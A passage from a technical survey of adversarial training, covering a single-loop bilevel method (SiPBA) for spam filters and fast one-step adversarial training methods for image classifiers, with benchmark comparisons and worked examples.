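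The square matrix is needed only because the solver works on all the equations at once. *A Single-Loop Gradient Algorithm for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization via Smooth Approximation* (Cao, Zeng and Zhang, 2025) uses a sequence of gradient steps instead. Its method, SiPBA, uses no second derivatives and does not solve the attacker's problem between updates of the detector.

SiPBA keeps two versions of the attack, u and v. The first tries to hurt the defender and the second tries to be as good as possible for the attacker. For a given detector, the method looks for the u that maximises and the v that minimises

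F(w, u) − ρ[f(w, u) − f(w, v)] + (σ/2)|v|² − σ(u · v)

The term with ρ penalises u for being worse for the attacker than v. If ρ is very large, u must be almost a best response, so it becomes the best response that hurts the defender most, as the pessimistic problem requires. The terms with σ pull v towards u and make the solution unique, which makes the resulting function of w smooth.

Finding the exact u and v for every detector would require an inner loop. SiPBA takes one step for each variable instead:

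1. u ← u + h × [∇_u F(w, u) − ρ∇_u f(w, u) − σv]
2. v ← v − h × [ρ∇_v f(w, v) + σ(v − u)]
3. w ← w − r × [∇_w F(w, u) − ρ(∇_w f(w, u) − ∇_w f(w, v))]

Here h and r are step sizes. The first two updates use the values from the previous round, and the third uses the new u and v. If a step takes a variable outside its permitted limits, the program moves it back within them. Over the rounds, ρ slowly increases, while σ and the step sizes shrink.

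SiPBA needs much less memory because it stores only the variables and their gradients. For m = 1,000 and q = 512, the detector and both versions of all the attacks amount to about a million numbers, or 8 MB, compared with 2.1 TB for the dense matrix. For all the malicious files in EMBER2024, these variables would take about 54 GB.

The penalty ρ is always finite, so SiPBA's attack differs somewhat from a true best response. Suppose the attacker's loss is u²/2, so its best response is u = 0, and the defender's loss is 4u − u²/2. Ignoring σ, SiPBA settles at u = 4/(1 + ρ), which is 0.36 for ρ = 10 and 0.04 for ρ = 100. The convergence theory requires ρ to grow without limit, but in the spam experiments it started at 10 and grew as the number of rounds to the power 0.01. After 20,000 rounds it would be only about 11. The theory requires the power to be below 1/16, so doubling ρ would take more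 than 65,000 rounds at any growth rate the theory allows.

### How fast SiPBA is

Cao and colleagues measured speed on an artificial problem with a known solution, in which each side controls n = 100 variables. They compared SiPBA with two versions of AdaProx, an earlier gradient method that uses an inner loop and second derivatives, and with two Scholtes methods, which solve relaxed versions of the KKT conditions. They ran each method from 10 random starting points, counted a run as successful if it reduced the relative error below 0.0001, and averaged the times over the successful runs.

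| Method | Successful runs | Average seconds |
|---|---|---|
| SiPBA | 10 of 10 | 1.03 |
| AdaProx-SG | 9 of 10 | 4.07 |
| Scholtes, compact | 1 of 10 | 23.12 |
| Scholtes, detailed | 1 of 10 | 23.81 |
| AdaProx-PD | 10 of 10 | 87.44 |

The Scholtes methods failed nine times out of ten, which matters more than their running times, since each of those comes from a single run. AdaProx-PD was slow, but its best run was more accurate than any of SiPBA's.

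SiPBA's speed also depends on the step sizes. Cao and colleagues found that multiplying the detector's initial step size by 10 cut the time to 0.1 seconds, while dividing it by 10 raised the time to 14.5 seconds. Dividing the attack's initial step size by 10 raised the time to 16.4 seconds. A badly chosen step size can therefore make SiPBA slower than AdaProx-SG, though Cao and colleagues also had to search for good settings for AdaProx.

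### Spam filters trained with SiPBA

Cao and colleagues then used SiPBA to train spam filters on four email collections: TREC06 (37,822 messages), TREC07 (75,419), EnronSpam (33,715) and LingSpam (2,893). They described each email by up to 9,000 terms. As in Brückner and Scheffer's model, the simulated attacker changes legitimate mail as well as spam.

They trained filters on one collection at a time and tested them on all four. The comparison includes the logarithmic loss and the hinge loss, which support vector machines use. The table gives the average accuracy over the four collections, in per cent. The SQP column shows Brückner and Scheffer's approach, and the last column shows ordinary training without an attacker.

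| Training collection | Loss | SiPBA | SQP | Ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC06 | Hinge | 85.5 | 85.1 | 81.0 |
| TREC06 | Logarithmic | 83.1 | 82.6 | 73.6 |
| TREC07 | Hinge | 67.5 | 62.3 | 57.7 |
| TREC07 | Logarithmic | 75.7 | 76.9 | 57.6 |
| EnronSpam | Hinge | 75.9 | 74.1 | 72.3 |
| EnronSpam | Logarithmic | 77.4 | 76.8 | 71.3 |
| LingSpam | Hinge | 75.0 | 64.6 | 57.1 |
| LingSpam | Logarithmic | 72.9 | 72.9 | 52.8 |

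Both game-theoretic methods did better on average than ordinary training in all eight rows. The two methods usually differed only slightly from each other. SQP was better with the logarithmic loss on TREC07, and the two tied with the same loss on LingSpam. Across the 32 pairings of a training method with a test collection, SiPBA had the higher accuracy in 21 and SQP in 10, and they tied in one. SQP's advantage was largest for filters trained on TREC07 with the logarithmic loss and tested on LingSpam, where it scored 70.1% and SiPBA scored 64.6%.

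The two solvers worked on different versions of the attacker's problem, so these differences do not reflect the quality of the solvers alone. SiPBA's version penalised the attacker only for changes along the 100 main directions of variation in the emails, on the assumption that these carry the meaning. SQP's version penalised changes to any feature, with a weight 100 times smaller. Cao and colleagues also set SiPBA's step sizes separately for each collection and loss, and the initial step size for the attacks ranged from 0.0000001 to 0.01. A defender with a new dataset would have to find a suitable value somewhere in that range.

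For large datasets, the main gap in this comparison is the lack of training times. SiPBA ran on collections with tens of thousands of emails, many more than the 2,000 training examples that Benfield and colleagues used, but its speed advantage was measured on other problems. The finished filters were also tested only on ordinary emails and never attacked, so the accuracy results show how well a filter transfers from one collection to another.

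### Where the guarantees apply

The convergence results for SiPBA assume that the attacker's loss is convex in the attack. They also assume that the defender's loss is strongly concave in the attack, meaning that the loss curves downwards at least as sharply as some fixed parabola. The first assumption excludes most attacks on neural networks. The second fails even for a simple spam filter that adds up weighted features, because its logarithmic loss curves upwards as the features change.

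With ρ = 10, the penalty term can outweigh this upward curve and make the combined function concave, which may explain why the method works on spam. But the theorem as stated does not cover those experiments, and the hinge loss does not have a gradient everywhere. Where the theorem applies, it guarantees only that some of the detectors found during training nearly satisfy a condition for a local optimum.

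The original theory also requires gradients over the whole training set at every step. Cao and colleagues used random batches of 256 images in a separate image recognition experiment, but left a theory for such batches to later work. *Single-Loop Gradient Algorithms for Pessimistic Bilevel Optimization Problems* (2026) provides one with Sto-SiPBA, a version for noisy gradients such as those from small batches. It proves convergence to points that satisfy a first-order condition for the pessimistic problem, but these may not be the best solutions. The proof requires further assumptions about how the attacker's set of best responses changes with the detector. Small-batch methods for attackers with a single best response have a longer history, which "Gradients that include the attacker's reaction" covers.

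## Attacking inside every training step, and cheaper attacks

The retraining loop trains a complete detector, attacks it and then trains another. Adversarial training combines these steps in one training run, so the defender never has to start again from scratch. The standard version, from Mądry and colleagues, uses PGD:

1. Take the next small batch of training examples.
2. Attack each example with K steps of PGD, using the network's current parameters.
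3. Compute the loss on the attacked examples with their correct labels, and update the parameters once.
4. Discard the attacks and go on to the next batch.

Each update changes the network only slightly, and the next attack targets the updated network. The update treats the attacked examples as fixed, which Danskin's theorem justifies if they are the worst ones permitted. The training set does not grow, because the program discards the attacks.

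Suppose a defender has 50,000 examples, attacks each one with ten-step PGD, and trains each network for 100 passes over the data. Ten rounds of retraining that keep all the earlier attacked examples take about 330 million gradient computations, nearly all of them for training on the growing dataset. One run of adversarial training takes 55 million, although it makes ten times as many attacks. This saving disappears for program files, which are much slower to attack.

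Ten of every eleven gradient computations in that run go into the attacks, so researchers have looked for cheaper ones.

### One backward run for two purposes

During a PGD attack, each backward run gives the gradient with respect to the input. The gradient with respect to the parameters uses mostly the same intermediate results, so a single backward run can supply both. Shafahi and colleagues used this in 2019 for "free" adversarial training:

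1. Add the current change δ to a batch of examples.
2. Run the network forwards and backwards once to get both gradients.
3. Update the parameters with one gradient and δ with the other, keeping δ within its limits.
4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 until the batch has had K turns, then keep δ and go on to the next batch.

Some changes fool a network on many different images, so a change found for one batch is a useful starting point for the next. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026), a paper on one-step training, uses 8 turns per batch and 10 passes over the data. This takes 80 gradient computations per image, the same as 80 passes of ordinary training. Eighty passes of adversarial training with seven-step PGD would take 640 per image.

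The saving has two drawbacks. The parameters change after every attack step, so each step uses a gradient from a slightly outdated network, whereas PGD attacks the same network K times. The network also trains on the same images several times in a row and makes fewer passes over the whole dataset.

Shafahi and colleagues reported that their method achieved robustness comparable to PGD training on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained networks 7 to 30 times faster than other strong methods. They also trained an ImageNet network in two days on one workstation with four Nvidia P100 GPUs, when adversarial training on ImageNet was generally impractical. The network kept 40% accuracy against PGD attacks.

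In later tests, free training gave somewhat lower robust accuracy than PGD training. On CIFAR-10, Teymourian and colleagues measured 42.2% for free training and 46.2% for ten-step PGD. Some papers still use free training, including *Defense That Attacks* (2025), but newer one-step methods give better results in about the same time.

### Repeating only the first layer

You Only Propagate Once (YOPO), another method from 2019, makes most of the attack steps shorter. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) explains that, for fixed parameters, the adversarial example interacts directly only with the weights of the network's first layer. The gradient with respect to the input is therefore a product of two parts:

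- how the first layer's output changes with the input, which requires only the first layer
- how the loss changes with the first layer's output, which requires the rest of the network

YOPO computes the gradient through the later layers once and reuses it for several attack steps, recomputing only the gradient through the first layer. If the first layer accounts for 5% of the network's computation, five attack steps take the equivalent of about 1.2 full gradient computations instead of 5.

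The reused part becomes less accurate as the input moves, unless the rest of the network responds linearly. If the first layer only computes weighted sums, the first part is constant too, so all the steps that reuse the other part go in the same direction and amount to one longer step. Neither Teymourian and colleagues nor the FastAT Benchmark, the largest recent comparison of fast methods, tests YOPO.

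### One step from a random start

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) needs the least computation of the gradient attacks because it takes a single step. It moves every feature by the full limit ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Some of the earliest adversarial training used FGSM, and Mądry and colleagues describe it as a one-step attempt to solve the attacker's problem. Training with FGSM computes one gradient for the attack and one for the update, so it takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training.

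Wong and colleagues revived one-step training in 2020 with a small modification. Their method first changes each pixel by a random amount between −ε and ε, then takes one step of size α and clips the total change to the same range. They recommend α = 10/255 for ε = 8/255. If the gradient is positive, a random change of −8/255 becomes +2/255, and any random change of −2/255 or above ends at the limit of 8/255. About five-eighths of the pixels reach the limit and the rest change by between 2/255 and 8/255, so the attacks are more varied than those of plain FGSM and slightly smaller on average.

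In the CIFAR-10 tests by Teymourian and colleagues, this method reached 42.5% robust accuracy on the PreActResNet-18 network, about the same as free training, but it often failed completely on two similar networks.

### Catastrophic overfitting

A network trained on one-step attacks can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure called catastrophic overfitting. It often happens within a single pass over the data. Accuracy on unmodified images can stay high and accuracy against FGSM can rise, so a defender who tests only with the training attack would think the network had improved.

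The table gives average accuracies on CIFAR-10 from Teymourian and colleagues, in per cent, over three runs.

| Network | Training attack | Unmodified images | FGSM | Ten-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | Plain FGSM | 83.80 | 69.65 | 0.01 |
| PreActResNet-18 | One step, random start | 82.61 | 53.32 | 47.16 |
| ResNet-18 | One step, random start | 78.90 | 66.18 | 15.95 |
| WideResNet-28 | One step, random start | 84.12 | 92.10 | 0.06 |
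| PreActResNet-18 | Ten-step PGD | 79.37 | 54.38 | 50.60 |

WideResNet-28 classified images attacked with FGSM more accurately than unmodified ones, but an attack that took ten smaller steps could fool it on almost any image. ResNet-18's accuracy against AutoAttack, a stronger set of attacks, varied widely between runs. It averaged 14.15% with a standard deviation of 20.01, which is what two runs at zero and one at about 42% would give. The same training program can therefore produce a reasonably robust network with one random seed and a network with no robustness with another.

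A single step fails when the loss curves too much between the original image and the attacked one. Suppose the loss is 0.1 + 0.5a − a²/16 after a change of size a, measured in units of 1/255. At a = 0 the loss is 0.1 and rising, so FGSM takes a full step to a = 8, where the loss is 0.1 again. It skips the highest loss, 1.1 at a = 4, which an attack with smaller steps would find.

Training on the overshot example makes the problem worse, because the update lowers the loss at a = 8 but does little to lower the peak. Teymourian and colleagues found this pattern in a network trained with a limit of 8/255. Training on attacks of one fixed size had made the network robust only to certain sizes. Its accuracy dropped sharply against one-step changes of 2/255 but stayed high against those of 6/255.

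### Measuring and reducing the curvature

In 2020 Andriushchenko and Flammarion linked the collapse to local non-linearity of the loss. If the loss were linear within the permitted limits, its gradient would be the same throughout them and a full FGSM step would give the strongest possible attack. They measured the departure from linearity using the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a randomly changed copy, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.

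Their remedy, GradAlign, adds 0.2 × (1 − cosine) to the training loss, which penalises the network when the directions differ. Computing this penalty lengthens training. In the FastAT Benchmark, Pan and Yao measured 5,612 seconds for GradAlign on CIFAR-10, nearly three times as long as plain FGSM, and 35,944 seconds on Tiny-ImageNet, longer than PGD training.

N-FGSM needs less computation. It starts from random changes of up to 2ε, takes a step of size ε, and does not bring the total back within ε, so some training examples have changes three times as large as those the network must withstand. In the benchmark, it took about as long to train as plain FGSM. Other methods penalise only the examples whose loss falls after the attack, since a fall shows that the step has overshot. "Gradients that include the attacker's reaction" covers methods that treat the attack and the update as a bi-level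 problem.

Defenders can also watch for the collapse. Teymourian and colleagues compare the input gradients from the attack and from the update that follows. Obtaining both takes almost no extra computation, for the same reason that free training works. In one run, the agreement between them started to fall at about batch 3,775, some 50 batches before the network's accuracies against FGSM and PGD visibly separated. A training program could use that warning to switch to multi-step attacks before the collapse.

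### Images the network already gets wrong

Some training images are more likely than others to trigger a collapse. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Error Amplification in Fast Adversarial Training*, divided each batch of 128 images into four groups according to the network's confidence in the correct class. They raised the attack limit from 8/255 to 16/255 for one group at a time. Training remained stable when the high-confidence images received the stronger attacks, but was prone to collapse when the low-confidence images did.

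The network was already misclassifying most of the low-confidence images. Zhao and colleagues argue that strong attacks on them make the error worse, because the network learns to recognise patterns in the attack instead of the image's content. In a second experiment, they divided the batch into 32 groups and halved the limit for the lowest-confidence group. Although this affected only four images per batch, accuracy on unmodified images rose by 1.06 percentage points and accuracy against PGD by 0.47.

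Their method therefore sets the limit separately for each image. With the default settings, the limit is 4/255 for about eight of the images in a batch that the network is least confident about, 12/255 for about eight of those it is most confident about, and 8/255 for the rest. When the network misclassifies an attacked image, the method also gives more weight to the correct class in the training label and less to the most likely wrong one. A penalty discourages large differences between the network's outputs before and after the attack step.

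On CIFAR-10, the network trained with the new method kept 59.33% accuracy against 50-step PGD, while FGSM-PGI, an earlier one-step method, kept 54.38%. Against AutoAttack, the new method kept 48.08% and FGSM-PGI kept 48.60%. Switching from PGD to AutoAttack lowered the new method's accuracy by 11 points and FGSM-PGI's by 6, so part of the new method's gain against PGD may come from making PGD less effective rather than making the network more robust.

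Zhao and colleagues also say that their method needs about a tenth of the computation of the ten-step methods in the comparison. That is the ratio of attack steps alone. If the parameter update is included, one-step training takes 2 gradient computations per example and ten-step training takes 11, so the ratio is closer to a fifth.

### Choosing the step size during training

SORA, the method from Teymourian and colleagues, tries to avoid overshooting by estimating how far the attack should go. Let s₁ be the slope of the loss in the attack direction before the step, and s₂ the slope after a step of size α. If the loss is quadratic along that line, the slope changes at a constant rate and the loss peaks at

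α* = α / (1 − s₂/s₁)

In the earlier example, the slope is 0.5 at the start and 0.25 after a step of 2. The formula gives 2/(1 − 0.5) = 4, which is where the peak was. If s₂ is at least as large as s₁, the loss is not levelling off and the attack should take the largest permitted step.

The backward run for the parameter update supplies s₂, but by then the attack on that batch is over, so SORA applies the estimate to the next batch. It also averages the slope ratio over many batches, replaces α in the formula with a fixed value of 0.02, and caps α* at 2ε. With ε = 8/255, the step reaches its cap of 16/255 when the average ratio is above about 0.68, and falls to about 5/255 when the ratio is zero. Each pixel then moves by a random amount between 0 and α*, which prevents the network from adapting to one size of attack.

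On CIFAR-10, SORA used the maximum step almost throughout training, so the formula made little difference. Its accuracy against AutoAttack with PreActResNet-18 was 43.8%, compared with 44.0% for the simpler N-FGSM. The formula mattered more on PathMNIST, a collection of medical images, where SORA kept adjusting the step. Removing the calculated step size reduced accuracy against ten-step PGD from 45.6% to 17.2%, while removing the random variation between pixels barely changed accuracy.

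Teymourian and colleagues also tested SORA on ImageNet-100, a smaller version of ImageNet. SORA's accuracy against AutoAttack was 18.6%, compared with 15.5% for N-FGSM and zero for plain FGSM. The advantage over N-FGSM was larger on unmodified images, where SORA scored 57.3% and N-FGSM 49.4%. These results come from single runs, and the table doesn't include a PGD-trained network for comparison.

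### The FastAT Benchmark

Papers on fast training often use different networks and training schedules, which makes their results hard to compare. Pan and Yao reimplemented over twenty methods in one codebase and trained each for 100 passes. On each dataset, all methods used the same network and no extra data. The table gives average accuracy against AutoAttack over three runs, training time in seconds, and peak memory.

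| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 time | CIFAR-100 accuracy | CIFAR-100 time | Tiny-ImageNet accuracy | Tiny-ImageNet time | Tiny-ImageNet memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, averaged parameters | 50.49% | 7,027 | 26.90% | 7,015 | 19.77% | 28,573 | 4.56 GB |
| LIET | 49.99% | 2,605 | 26.64% | 2,344 | 19.88% | 11,463 | 4.61 GB |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 2,647 | 26.29% | 2,657 | 19.55% | 11,200 | 18.57 GB |
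| NuAT | 50.10% | 2,937 | 14.41% | 3,092 | 10.20% | 15,309 | 6.58 GB |
| FGSM-RS-CS | 48.64% | 1,824 | 26.20% | 1,878 | 18.74% | 10,000 | 6.64 GB |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 1,941 | 24.86% | 2,063 | 18.79% | 8,163 | 4.56 GB |
| Free training | 44.34% | 1,979 | 21.76% | 1,981 | 13.51% | 8,293 | 4.57 GB |
| One step, random start | 43.09% | 1,902 | 21.42% | 2,066 | 16.33% | 8,129 | 4.56 GB |

LIET removes label information during training to prevent the collapse, and FGSM-PGI starts each attack from information saved earlier in training. NuAT penalises inconsistent outputs for similar inputs. FGSM-RS-CS is a version of the random-start method designed to converge more smoothly.

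Pan and Yao conclude that well-designed one-step methods can match or surpass PGD training. LIET's results support the claim that they can match it, coming within about half a point of PGD training on all three datasets. LIET also trains 2.5 to 3 times as fast. The evidence that it surpasses PGD training is weak, because its lead on Tiny-ImageNet is only 0.11 points, less than the standard deviation of the PGD runs. LIET scores higher than PGD training on every dataset against 50-step PGD, but most or all of that advantage disappears under AutoAttack.

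The comparison also depends on which version of PGD training the defender chooses. The benchmark lists a second, weaker version that scored 44.33% on CIFAR-10. The better version averages the network's parameters over many updates, which adds about 1% to the training time. Pan and Yao write that they applied averaging to every method, but the weaker version is an exception, so a one-step method that beats it may do so only because of the averaging.

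### Stability on harder data

Pan and Yao also report that training tends to become less stable as the datasets get harder. The clearest case is NuAT, which was the most robust one-step method on CIFAR-10 but had about half the accuracy of PGD training on the other two datasets.

The benchmark's figures do not show a general trend across datasets, however. From CIFAR-10 to Tiny-ImageNet, the standard deviation of AutoAttack accuracy rose from 0.30 to 3.77 for plain FGSM, but fell from 5.33 to 0.67 for the random-start method. It also fell from 25.27 to 0.21 for ELLE, a method that penalises curvature. LIET and FGSM-PGI were stable on all three datasets. The choice of method therefore seems to matter more for stability than the difficulty of the dataset, at least on these three.

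The benchmark may also hide collapses. Pan and Yao set aside some images, tested the network on them with ten-step PGD during training, and kept the version that did best. If a network collapses halfway through, this procedure returns a version from before the collapse. That may be why plain FGSM scored 37.28% against AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 in the benchmark and zero in the tests by Teymourian and colleagues. Keeping the best version is a sensible precaution for a defender, but it makes the final scores a poor measure of how often training failed.

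PathMNIST is a harder test of the claim that one-step methods match PGD. The table shows the AutoAttack accuracies that Teymourian and colleagues measured on PreActResNet-18. Runs per batch are for a single pass over the data, and free training makes fewer passes.

| Training method | Forward and backward runs per batch | CIFAR-10 | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, random start | 2 and 2 | 42.48% | 1.03% |
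| N-FGSM | 2 and 2 | 43.95% | 1.90% |
| GradAlign | 3 and 2 | 42.49% | 0.77% |
| ELLE | 3 and 2 | 40.63% | 34.60% |
| NuAT | 4 and 2 | 45.90% | 10.43% |
| SORA | 2 and 2 | 43.83% | 35.54% |
| Free training | 8 and 8 | 42.23% | 31.62% |
| Two-step PGD | 3 and 3 | 42.30% | 40.84% |
| Ten-step PGD | 11 and 11 | 46.15% | 50.70% |

NuAT is the best one-step method on CIFAR-10, only a quarter of a point behind ten-step PGD, but it is 40 points behind on PathMNIST. The best one-step method there, SORA, is 15 points behind, and three others that worked on CIFAR-10 have almost no robustness. The comparison does not include LIET or FGSM-PGI, the most consistent one-step methods in the benchmark. The gap also differs between medical datasets. On TissueMNIST, from the same collection as PathMNIST, N-FGSM reached 48.15% and ten-step PGD 48.56%.

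Most of the older methods ran with settings their designers recommended for other datasets, and some improve with tuning. Halving N-FGSM's step size raised its accuracy against ten-step PGD on PathMNIST from 18.8% to 37.1%. A stronger penalty brought ELLE to 44.2%, slightly above SORA's 43.6%, although ELLE takes about twice as long to train and uses three times as much memory.

Tuning can use up the time that a one-step method saves. Five trial runs with 2 gradient computations per example require 10 computations per example in total, almost as many as the 11 in one run of ten-step PGD. Teymourian and colleagues therefore argue that a fast method should work with fixed settings, and that a defender who has to tune extensively might as well use PGD.

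Multi-step training can also fail. TRADES uses ten attack steps and balances accuracy on unmodified images against robustness. With two of the four networks, it scored 18.64% on PathMNIST whether or not the images were attacked, which is the score a network gets by giving the same answer for every image.

Two-step PGD was more dependable than SORA in these tests. It takes 50% more computation, but on PathMNIST it was 3 to 9 points more accurate against AutoAttack on all four networks. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.5 points less accurate on PreActResNet-18. All these experiments used images, so a defender training a malware or spam detector has no tested settings to copy. Two-step PGD may be a safer starting point for them than a one-step method that needs tuning.

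## Gradients that include the attacker's reaction

The fast methods in the previous section leave out the implicit gradient, the part of the total gradient that accounts for the attacker's response to the new parameters. Including it gives a better update but requires second derivatives of the attacker's loss and two or three times the computation.

### Where the second derivatives come from

At a best response inside the attacker's limits, the gradient of the attacker's loss is zero: ∇_δ f(w, δ*(w)) = 0. This remains true when w changes slightly, so the two effects of the change must cancel:

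∇²_δw f + ∇²_δδ f × (dδ*/dw) = 0

Here ∇²_δδ f is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to the attacker's features, and ∇²_δw f holds the mixed second derivatives, one for each pairing of a feature with a parameter. Solving for the attacker's reaction gives

dδ*/dw = −[∇²_δδ f]⁻¹ ∇²_δw f

For example, suppose a spam message has one feature with the value 4, and its score is w times that feature. The attacker changes the feature by the δ that minimises the new score plus δ²/4, which is δ = −2w. The derivative of this response with respect to w is −2. The formula gives the same value, because the second derivative of the attacker's objective with respect to δ is 0.5, the mixed derivative with respect to δ and w is 1, and −1/0.5 = −2.

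At w = 1 the attacker lowers the feature to 2, so the message scores 2. The direct term of the gradient is +2, but the attacker's reaction contributes −2, so the total is zero and w = 1 is the best weight. A defender who followed only the direct term would keep raising w to 2, where the attacker lowers the feature to 0 and the message scores 0.

A feature at its limit usually stays there when w changes slightly, so its reaction is zero. In a min-max problem with an exact attack, the slope of the loss is zero for every feature inside its limits, so the implicit gradient vanishes in both cases. Zhang and colleagues argue in an appendix that limits on the attacker prevent the term from vanishing, but their own optimality conditions lead to this cancellation. The term is therefore worth considering when the two losses differ, or when the attack stops well short of the best response.

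### Three ways round the matrix

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so its second-derivative matrix has 9.4 million entries and takes 38 MB at 4 bytes each. For a network with 11.2 million parameters, the mixed derivatives for the same image would take 137 GB. Practical methods compute the product of a matrix and a vector without storing the matrix. They do this by computing the gradient of a gradient, which takes roughly as long as two ordinary gradient computations.

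One approach is to differentiate through the attack by storing the intermediate results of all K attack steps and working backwards through them, so memory grows with K. This approach fails with standard PGD, which moves each feature according to the sign of its gradient. The sign does not change when w changes slightly, except at isolated points, so the computed reaction is zero. Zhang and colleagues use this fact to interpret ordinary one-step training as a bi-level method whose implicit gradient is zero. An attack that uses the gradient itself, rather than only its sign, avoids this zero reaction.

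Another approach solves ∇²_δδ f × u = ∂F/∂δ for the vector u, using J steps of an iterative solver, and then multiplies u by the mixed derivatives. Memory use no longer depends on K, but the formula assumes the attack has nearly reached a best response.

Penalty methods use only first derivatives. They compute the ordinary best response v and a second attack u, which minimises F + ρf for a large number ρ. The implicit gradient is then approximately

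ρ × [∇_w f(w, u) − ∇_w f(w, v)]

In the example, let the defender's loss be minus the score. With w = 1 and ρ = 10, v is −2 and u is −1.8. The gradients in the brackets differ by 0.2, which gives the correct implicit gradient of 2. The direct term, computed at u, is −2.2 instead of −2, so the total is −0.2 instead of zero. A larger ρ reduces this error but magnifies any inaccuracy in the two attacks. SiPBA, the single-loop method described earlier, is a pessimistic version of this approach.

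The table gives rough counts per attacked example, assuming that both losses use the same network output.

| Method | Gradient computations per update | With K = 10, J = 5 | Memory | Use with small batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct term only | K + 1 | 11 | As in ordinary training | Yes |
| Differentiating through the attack | 3K + 1 | 31 | Grows with K | Yes |
| Iterative linear solve | K + 2J + 3 | 23 | About twice ordinary training | Yes |
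| Penalty, new attacks each time | 2K + 2 | 22 | Ordinary training plus a second attack | Yes |
| Penalty, one step per attack | 4 | 4 | Two stored attacks for every example | Yes, but stored attacks become outdated |

Small batches work because each attacked example has its own lower-level problem. If the attacker chooses one set of settings for all messages, as in the message generator of Benfield and colleagues, a batch gives only a noisy estimate of the matrix, and inverting that estimate introduces a bias. Some stochastic bi-level methods reduce this bias by carrying their solution of the linear equations from one batch to the next. In *Bilevel Optimization for Adversarial Learning Problems*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) developed a single-loop stochastic method and proved that it converges. They tested it on image generators and on training that is robust to changes in the network's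 parameters, not on evasion attacks.

### FAST-BAT

Zhang and colleagues avoid the matrix by giving the attacker an easier problem. Their method, FAST-BAT, starts from a change z and computes g, the gradient of the attacker's loss there. The attacker then minimises

(δ − z) · g + (λ/2)|δ − z|²

within the limits on each pixel. The solution is z − g/λ, with any pixel that passes its limit moved back to it. For ε = 8/255, the method uses λ = 0.051. If z is zero, a pixel with g = −0.002 would move by 10/255, so it stops at 8/255. A pixel with g = −0.0005 moves by 2.5/255 and stays inside its limit.

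The second-derivative matrix of this simplified problem is λ times the identity matrix, so inverting it only means dividing by λ. When the attacker's loss is the opposite of the training loss ℓ, the update is

w ← w − α₁ ∇_w ℓ − (α₂/λ) ∇²_wδ ℓ × h

where h is the gradient of ℓ for pixels inside their limits, and zero for the others. Zhang and colleagues take the mixed derivatives from the original loss at the finished attack and assume that its second derivatives with respect to the pixels are negligible. Including those second derivatives changed robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 48.83% to 49.13%, but raised the time per pass from 61.4 to 82.6 seconds.

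In the full gradient of the simplified problem, α₂ would equal α₁. But Zhang and colleagues set α₂/λ to 0.1α₁, which makes α₂ about 0.5% of α₁ at ε = 8/255. FAST-BAT therefore includes only a small fraction of the attacker's calculated reaction.

The last term is proportional to the gradient of |h|²/2, so it penalises the network for being sensitive to pixels that have not reached their limits. It has the same effect as a common regulariser applied only to those pixels, although Zhang and colleagues say that their method uses no explicit regularisation.

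The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for PreActResNet-18 after 20 passes over the training data, averaged over 10 runs. FAST-AT is one-step training from a random start, and FAST-AT-GA adds the GradAlign penalty. Accuracies are percentages, and each network was tested against attacks of the size used in its training.

| Method | Unmodified, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 | Unmodified, 16/255 | AutoAttack, 16/255 | Minutes |
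|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FAST-AT | 82.39 | 41.87 | 44.15 | 12.49 | 7.7 |
| FAST-AT-GA | 79.71 | 43.24 | 58.29 | 17.97 | 25.1 |
| FAST-BAT | 79.97 | 45.19 | 68.16 | 18.79 | 20.5 |
| Seven-step PGD | 81.43 | 47.05 | 61.55 | 22.99 | 121.5 |

FAST-BAT was more robust than both one-step methods, and with a limit of 16/255 it also kept much more accuracy on unmodified images. Training with seven-step PGD produced even more robust models. On ImageNet, with a limit of 2/255, FAST-BAT had a smaller advantage over FAST-AT, with 44.64% accuracy under a 50-step PGD attack compared with 43.43%.

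FAST-BAT needs about five gradient computations per example: one to find z, one for the attack, one for the training loss and two for the mixed derivatives. FAST-AT needs two, so the measured time ratio of 2.7 is close to the expected ratio of about 2.5. Seven-step PGD needs eight computations, four times as many as FAST-AT, but took nearly 16 times as long. Each method ran with its original settings, and FAST-AT's include faster, lower-precision arithmetic, which may account for part of the difference.

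Four-step PGD should take about as long as FAST-BAT, judging by the number of gradients each computes, but the study does not include it. Two-step PGD reached 41.73% accuracy against AutoAttack at 8/255 and seven-step PGD reached 47.05%, so a four-step version could plausibly match FAST-BAT's 45.19%.

FAST-BAT's robustness depends heavily on the choice of z. By default, it finds z by taking a gradient step, so the whole attack has two steps. When Zhang and colleagues used a random z at 16/255 instead, accuracy against 50-step PGD fell from 27.69% to 21.25%, slightly below FAST-AT's 21.83%. The implicit gradient therefore did not prevent the collapse without the extra attack step. They also report that robust accuracy fell to 20.53% when α₂ was too small, which suggests that the implicit-gradient term does contribute. None of their tests removes only this term, so its separate effect is unclear.

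### An attacker who maximises the wrong loss

FAST-BAT changes the attacker's problem to make it easier to solve. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* changes it because the usual training loss can lead the attacker away from a successful attack. The loss is an upper bound on the number of errors, so the defender can limit errors by lowering it, but the attacker can raise the loss without causing any errors.

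An attacker who maximises the classifier's loss can end up choosing an attack that fails. With ten classes, one attack might give the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The classifier is still right, although its loss is 2.21. Another attack might give the correct class 0.49 and one wrong class 0.51. This makes the classifier wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so the attacker would choose the first attack.

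The same can happen with a linear classifier. The paper gives an example with three classes, whose scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁, and an input at x₁ = 0, x₂ = −1. The first class is correct, and the attacker can move the input by up to 0.8. Maximising the loss moves it straight to (0, −0.2), where the correct class still has the highest score, 0.2 against 0 for the other two. A diagonal move to about (0.57, −0.43) gives the third class 0.57 and the correct class 0.43, so the attack succeeds.

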